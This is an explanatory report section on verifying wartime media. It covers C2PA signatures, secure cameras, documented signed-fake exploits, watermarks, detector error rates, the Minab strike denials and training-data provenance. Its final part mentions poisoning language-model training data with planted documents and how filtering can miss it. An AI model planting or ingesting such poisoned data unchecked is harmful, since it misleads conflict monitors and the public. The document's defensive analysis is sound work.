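The best-known standard for combining these steps comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes a signed record that travels with the file. If an editor crops a photo in software that supports the standard, the software adds the crop to the record and signs it. A checking program gives one of three main results: the file has no record, it is "valid" (the file and record are intact), or it is "trusted" (the signer is also on C2PA's list of approved signers). B could get "valid" by signing a video with its own key, so a monitor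 should check who signed it. C2PA (2025) describes a separate list of approved time-stamp services.

Finally, a custody log records who held the file, when they passed it on and what they did to it.

| Step | What it shows | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file hasn't changed since someone calculated the hash | Quiet alteration in the archive | Anything done earlier |
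| Time stamp | The file existed by a certain time | Backdating | Old footage presented as new |
| Device signature | A particular camera's key signed the file | Forgery by someone without the key | A misused key, or a photo of a screen |
| Signed edit record | Which edits the software recorded | Hidden changes to a signed file | Deleting the whole record |
| Custody log | Who held the file and when | Swapping the file on the way | A fake at the start of the chain |

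The last weakness allowed AI images into *Der Spiegel* during the 2026 Iran war. DW reports that the magazine got them from three reputable photo agencies. All three had got them from the French agency Abaca Press, which had got them from an Iranian agency, SalamPix. Tracing the pictures back identified the source, and many agencies then blocked it or took other measures.

### Secure cameras, apps and satellites

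In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image, a camera mode for the iPhone 18 Pro. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls it the most reliable way so far to ensure that a photo shows reality. Apple briefed him before the launch, and he has spent years building and promoting similar tools at WITNESS, a human rights group.

The image sensor signs the raw picture, together with an earliest possible capture time, before any software can change it. The phone's security chip then signs details such as the zoom, and the phone adds a latest possible capture time soon afterwards. If the user later "develops" the picture, Apple's servers check the signatures, make the minimum changes needed to display it, and add Apple's signature. Apple can also revoke a sensor if its pictures stop resembling what such a sensor should physically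 produce.

B could still point the phone at a screen showing a fake. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection, and Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographed screens. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a check that the subject was three-dimensional, which would expose a photo of a flat screen but not a staged scene.

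Human rights groups have developed apps for phones without such hardware. eyeWitness to Atrocities, from the International Bar Association, records the time and place with each picture or video and stores a copy on a secure server, so it covers both how the file was recorded and how it was kept afterwards. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, a study by Alimardani and Rigot (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, recommends ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses encrypt evidence and control the identifying data attached to it.

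That control matters because a good provenance record can endanger the person who made it. After Iran's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. Witnesses in Shiraz photographed only the blood on the pavement, because raising a phone higher risked attracting attention. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that products built on the standard could override its privacy protections.

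Apple's approach doesn't require location data and puts the same Apple signature on every Reference Image. This protects witnesses, but the signature can't show whether two pictures of a shelling came from two people or from one person with one phone.

A satellite company could sign its images too, ideally as soon as the data reaches the ground. The images then go through several rounds of correction for colour, angle and terrain, and each round changes the hash, so the company would have to sign a record of each round. A monitor who buys through a reseller could then check that nobody had added guns or removed a missile battery along the way. Publicly documented cases of companies routinely signing their images like this are hard to find. A signature also wouldn't help if the supplier made the change, because Yandex, for example, could have put a valid signature on its copied forest.

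### A real flag in a village that B doesn't hold

Suppose two of B's soldiers slip into a village at dawn, raise a flag and film it with a secure camera. The file's hash matches, its time stamps place the recording between 5:10 and 5:20, its signature comes from an approved device, and its edit history shows no changes. Geolocation confirms that the video was filmed in the village. B then announces that it has captured the village, although A's troops hold all but one street and the two soldiers leave at 5:30.

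Every check gives a correct result because none of them tests who controls the village. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that valid provenance "is not proof that the content is true". Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* makes the same point about signed photographs of staged scenes.

A signature is still useful evidence. In the earlier example, a flag video from B left the probability of control at 20% once AI could add the soldiers. If B signs every real video and can't get a valid signature on a fake, a signed video shows that soldiers really reached the village. That raises the probability to 33%, as it did when they had to slip in to film. The signature rules out AI fakery but not infiltration, so a signed video from the same street a week later would help more than any further check on the first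 one.

Alimardani and Rigot describe a case in which authentic footage carried a misleading message. In May 2025 a video showed people cheering for food at an aid site in Rafah run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which the United States and Israel backed. Social media users called the video AI-generated, but the forensic expert Hany Farid found no sign that it was. In Alimardani and Rigot's view, the footage was real but was used deceptively to suggest that Palestinians welcomed the foundation.

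Software that displays provenance records can make this limit clear to users. Since September 2026, Google Messages has let Android users see how a supported photo, video or audio file was made or edited. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, points out that the feature doesn't tell them whether the content is real. An AI tool that raised its confidence score for a whole event because a file was marked "trusted" would lose the distinction between how a file was made and whether its content is real.

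### Fakes with valid signatures

The assumption that B can't sign a fake is also doubtful. In 2025 a photographer known as Horshack showed that Nikon's Z6 III camera could put a valid signature on an image it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes a later test in which the signed file was an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate (the document that vouches for a camera's key) it had issued.

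That didn't solve the problem, because cameras that stayed disconnected from Nikon's online service could still sign photos, and online checking tools still accepted the results. According to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, the standard checking procedure could have looked up whether a certificate had been revoked, but didn't. Nikon still hadn't restored the service by early 2026, according to Fstoppers.

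A checking tool shouldn't reject a photo that a witness signed in 2024 just because the camera's certificate expired in 2026. C2PA designed its records to outlast the keys that signed them. But if someone has misused a key, the tool needs to reject everything signed with it after the misuse began. To do that, it needs the date the misuse began, and it depends on each file's time stamp to show whether the file was signed before or after.

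Phones have had similar trouble. In August 2026 David Buchanan, a security researcher, published an AI-generated picture that C2PA's checking site accepted as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel camera app. YouTube also wrongly labelled one of his videos "captured with a camera". In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) says he chose the Pixel app because it had the highest security rating C2PA currently defines, and argues that Google can't realistically fix the weakness in existing phones. Young and colleagues had written in January that secure signing was hard on PCs but "relatively tractable" on current phones, which now looks optimistic.

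In October Buchanan produced a picture whose valid record and time stamp seemed to show that he had known the winning lottery numbers hours before the draw. The time-stamp service had worked properly, but C2PA allows parts of a file to lie outside the signature, and someone can change those parts without invalidating the signature. This contradicts C2PA's general assurance that any modification will break the link between a file and its record.

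Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in an academic analysis, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. They found that approved checking tools accepted records signed with certificates known to be compromised, and that different tools gave inconsistent results. They also found that C2PA's conformance programme approved products without a technical review. They studied version 2.2 of the standard and an early version of the programme. C2PA has since adopted some of their suggestions and moved on to version 2.4, so part of the criticism may be out of date, but Buchanan's demonstrations are more recent.

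None of these cases involved a party to a conflict, but they matter for monitoring because B owns its soldiers' phones and has plenty of time to tamper with them. A signature on a resident's video is therefore stronger evidence than one on a video from B's press office, even if both videos were filmed on the same model of phone.

### Why most authentic footage is unsigned

By mid-May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme, which had been running for less than a year. Signed pictures may still be rare, though. Goedecke, a software engineer, cites figures from the picture-analysis site FotoForensics, where about 600 of the 900,000 images processed each year are signed (0.07%). Nearly all of those 600 were AI-generated. The site's users aren't typical, so the rate for wartime footage could be different.

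Manufacturers have also used the standard in different ways. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) found that Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones signed photos only if they included AI edits, so ordinary photos got no record. As of December 2026, Sony's service covers still pictures but not video, and users have to switch on Apple's Reference Image.

A signed file can easily lose its provenance data. C2PA warns that this can happen when someone takes a screenshot or exports the file through software that removes the data. Social media platforms may also remove it on upload. Young and colleagues describe a California law that will require large platforms to keep provenance data from January 2027 where technically feasible, and camera makers to offer it from 2028.

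C2PA advises people to treat files with missing or invalid records "cautiously". That makes sense for invalid records, and a monitor can calculate how much caution a missing one justifies. Suppose 20% of the videos from the front line are fake, and 1% of the genuine videos have a record but none of the fakes do. A missing record would then raise the probability that a video is fake only from 20% to 20.2%, because 99% of genuine videos lack one too. If 90% of genuine videos had records, a missing one would raise the probability to 71%.

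A tool that rejected unsigned videos would discard almost all wartime footage. The videos it kept would come mostly from people who had new phones and felt safe enough to use the signing feature, which is more likely to be true of an army press office than of a villager.

### Watermarks on AI output

AI companies can also mark what their models generate with an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels or sound that a matching program can detect later. Unlike a signed record, the watermark can often survive a screenshot.

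Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* reports that a SynthID watermark identified a picture as made with OpenAI's tools. The picture supposedly showed a player commemorating the children killed at a school in Minab. Members of the team had held up school bags in March, so the fake depicted a real tribute.

A watermark is good evidence that AI was used, but little can be concluded from its absence. Many models that anyone can download don't add watermarks, and Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed them almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Young and colleagues also expect sophisticated groups, such as governments, to be able to defeat signed records, watermarks and other matching methods.

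Watermarks can also discredit real pictures. B could take a genuine photo of shelling by its own forces, use an AI editor to change a patch of sky, and circulate the result. The watermark would correctly show that AI had altered the file, and many viewers would conclude that the shelling was invented. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" attacks for tactics that make real material look synthetic or synthetic material look real. They suggest that checking tools should show which part of a picture someone edited.

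A third method, fingerprinting, calculates a code that stays similar when someone compresses or crops a picture. It can link a degraded copy to an archived original, which helps find old footage presented as new. Unrelated pictures sometimes have matching codes, so a person still has to compare the two.

### How far to trust an AI detector

Detectors look for traces of AI in a file that has no record or watermark. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's detectors could be about 95% accurate when the AI model involved is known and nobody has tried to evade detection. This is the company's rough estimate of its own product. Young and colleagues also cite independent research from 2025 in which off-the-shelf detectors scored below 70% on difficult images from leading AI tools. Deliberate attacks often reduced the share of fakes that detectors caught to below 70%, and sometimes to below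 30%.

Real footage with a small AI addition is harder to recognise than a wholly generated scene, which is a problem for anyone checking the flag videos from Ukraine. Compression makes detection harder still because it discards fine detail, including some of the traces that detectors use. Monitors most need to know how often a detector would mistake genuine wartime video for fake after a messaging app has compressed it, but the scores above don't show this.

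The next table shows why. It assumes that 20 of 1,000 videos are fake and uses invented error rates.

| | Original files | Compressed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes that the detector flags | 19 of 20 (95%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Genuine videos that it flags | 49 of 980 (5%) | 98 of 980 (10%) |
| Chance that a flagged video is fake | 28% | 12.5% |

Even the better detector is wrong about most of the videos it flags, because genuine videos far outnumber fake ones. If half the videos were fake, 95% of its flags would be correct. A monitor could reasonably use it to choose which videos a person examines first, but not to reject videos automatically.

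A party that wants to deny a genuine video can try one detector after another and publish only the result it likes. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine videos as fake, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a particular video is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real detectors probably share some errors, which would lower that figure. A monitor should therefore ask how many detectors the party used and what the others showed.

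Young and colleagues point out that as detectors become more accurate, people will trust them more, so the remaining mistakes will do more damage.

### Denial of the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. People on different sides of Iranian politics and the war then made two separate accusations that evidence of the attack had been faked with AI.

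In the first case, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot report that later checks confirmed the photograph was authentic, but they don't describe those checks. They see the case as a reversal of roles, because the Iranian state has long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication.

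The second concerned responsibility for the strike. *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in July President Donald Trump suggested that photographs of US munitions at the school "are AI". He also said he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Democrats in Congress had just asked him to release the US military's investigation.

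Several kinds of evidence contradict him:

- A satellite image that Reuters annotated shows damage to the school and other buildings.
- Bellingcat geolocated footage of the strike.
- Experts told Reuters that a video appeared to show a US Tomahawk missile hitting near the school.
- Photographs from the site show fragments of US-made missiles.
- Internal US military inquiries pointed to American responsibility.

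Hindustan Times' *Investigation* presents the first three, and Zhang describes the last two. They are evidence about different questions. The satellite image shows that something hit the school but not who fired it, and the missile video helps establish who fired it but not how many people died. The inquiries are especially strong evidence because the US military had strong reason to prefer a different conclusion. No public account credits a C2PA signature or an AI detector with settling the matter. Verifying the photograph of the graves did not establish who was responsible, so a monitor should treat the photograph's authenticity and responsibility for the strike as separate disputes.

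Researchers use the term "liar's dividend", which dates from 2018, for the benefit of dismissing real evidence as fake. Alimardani and Rigot give other examples. In April 2024 someone used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital, and others circulated the result as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were fake. The investigator Tal Hagin traced it to the real photograph, but the altered version kept spreading. Bluesky users also accused Saeed Ismail, a displaced man raising money for food in Gaza, of being an AI creation because the text on his blanket was garbled, although misspelled English is common on cheap textiles.

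Fakes made to support a true claim can have the same effect. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran, supposedly from the January crackdown. Fact-checkers exposed it, and Alimardani and Rigot argue that this helped the Iranian government present all evidence of the killings as suspect. Their argument is plausible, but they present individual cases and don't measure how many people changed their minds.

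A monitor can prepare for a denial on the day a file arrives by saving the best available copy and getting a time stamp for its hash. If B circulates a three-legged version a week later, the monitor can prove that the normal version already existed. That would rule out the claim that someone made the normal version by cleaning up B's, though it wouldn't show that the normal version was authentic.

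### Tracing what went into a model

Developers can keep similar records for the text they use to train a model. The record for each document would include its web address, the date of collection, a hash, the filters the document passed and the versions of the model trained on it. If researchers discovered that a local news site was a front for B, a developer could use these records to find the site's pages and retrain a small conflict classifier without them.

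Before training begins, developers can try to filter out bad material by blocking known propaganda sites, removing duplicates and using a classifier to discard low-quality text. Exact hashes find only identical copies, so developers also compare documents for similar wording, though a thorough AI rewrite may still get through. A quality filter might catch the random words in the experiment with 250 poisoned documents, but there is no obvious reason it would reject a well-written article about a shelling that never happened. Blocking B's news agency would also remove its accurate reports of attacks by A, and the model might then become worse at recognising such attacks.

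These records trace documents rather than the ideas in them, so if a respected newspaper repeated B's false story, the record would list the newspaper rather than B. The records also can't show which document led to a particular answer, because training mixes the influence of millions of documents into the same parameters.

A monitoring service that rents a commercial model usually can't see these records, just as DFRLab couldn't when it examined Common Crawl. The service therefore has to rely on testing the model's answers about A and B.
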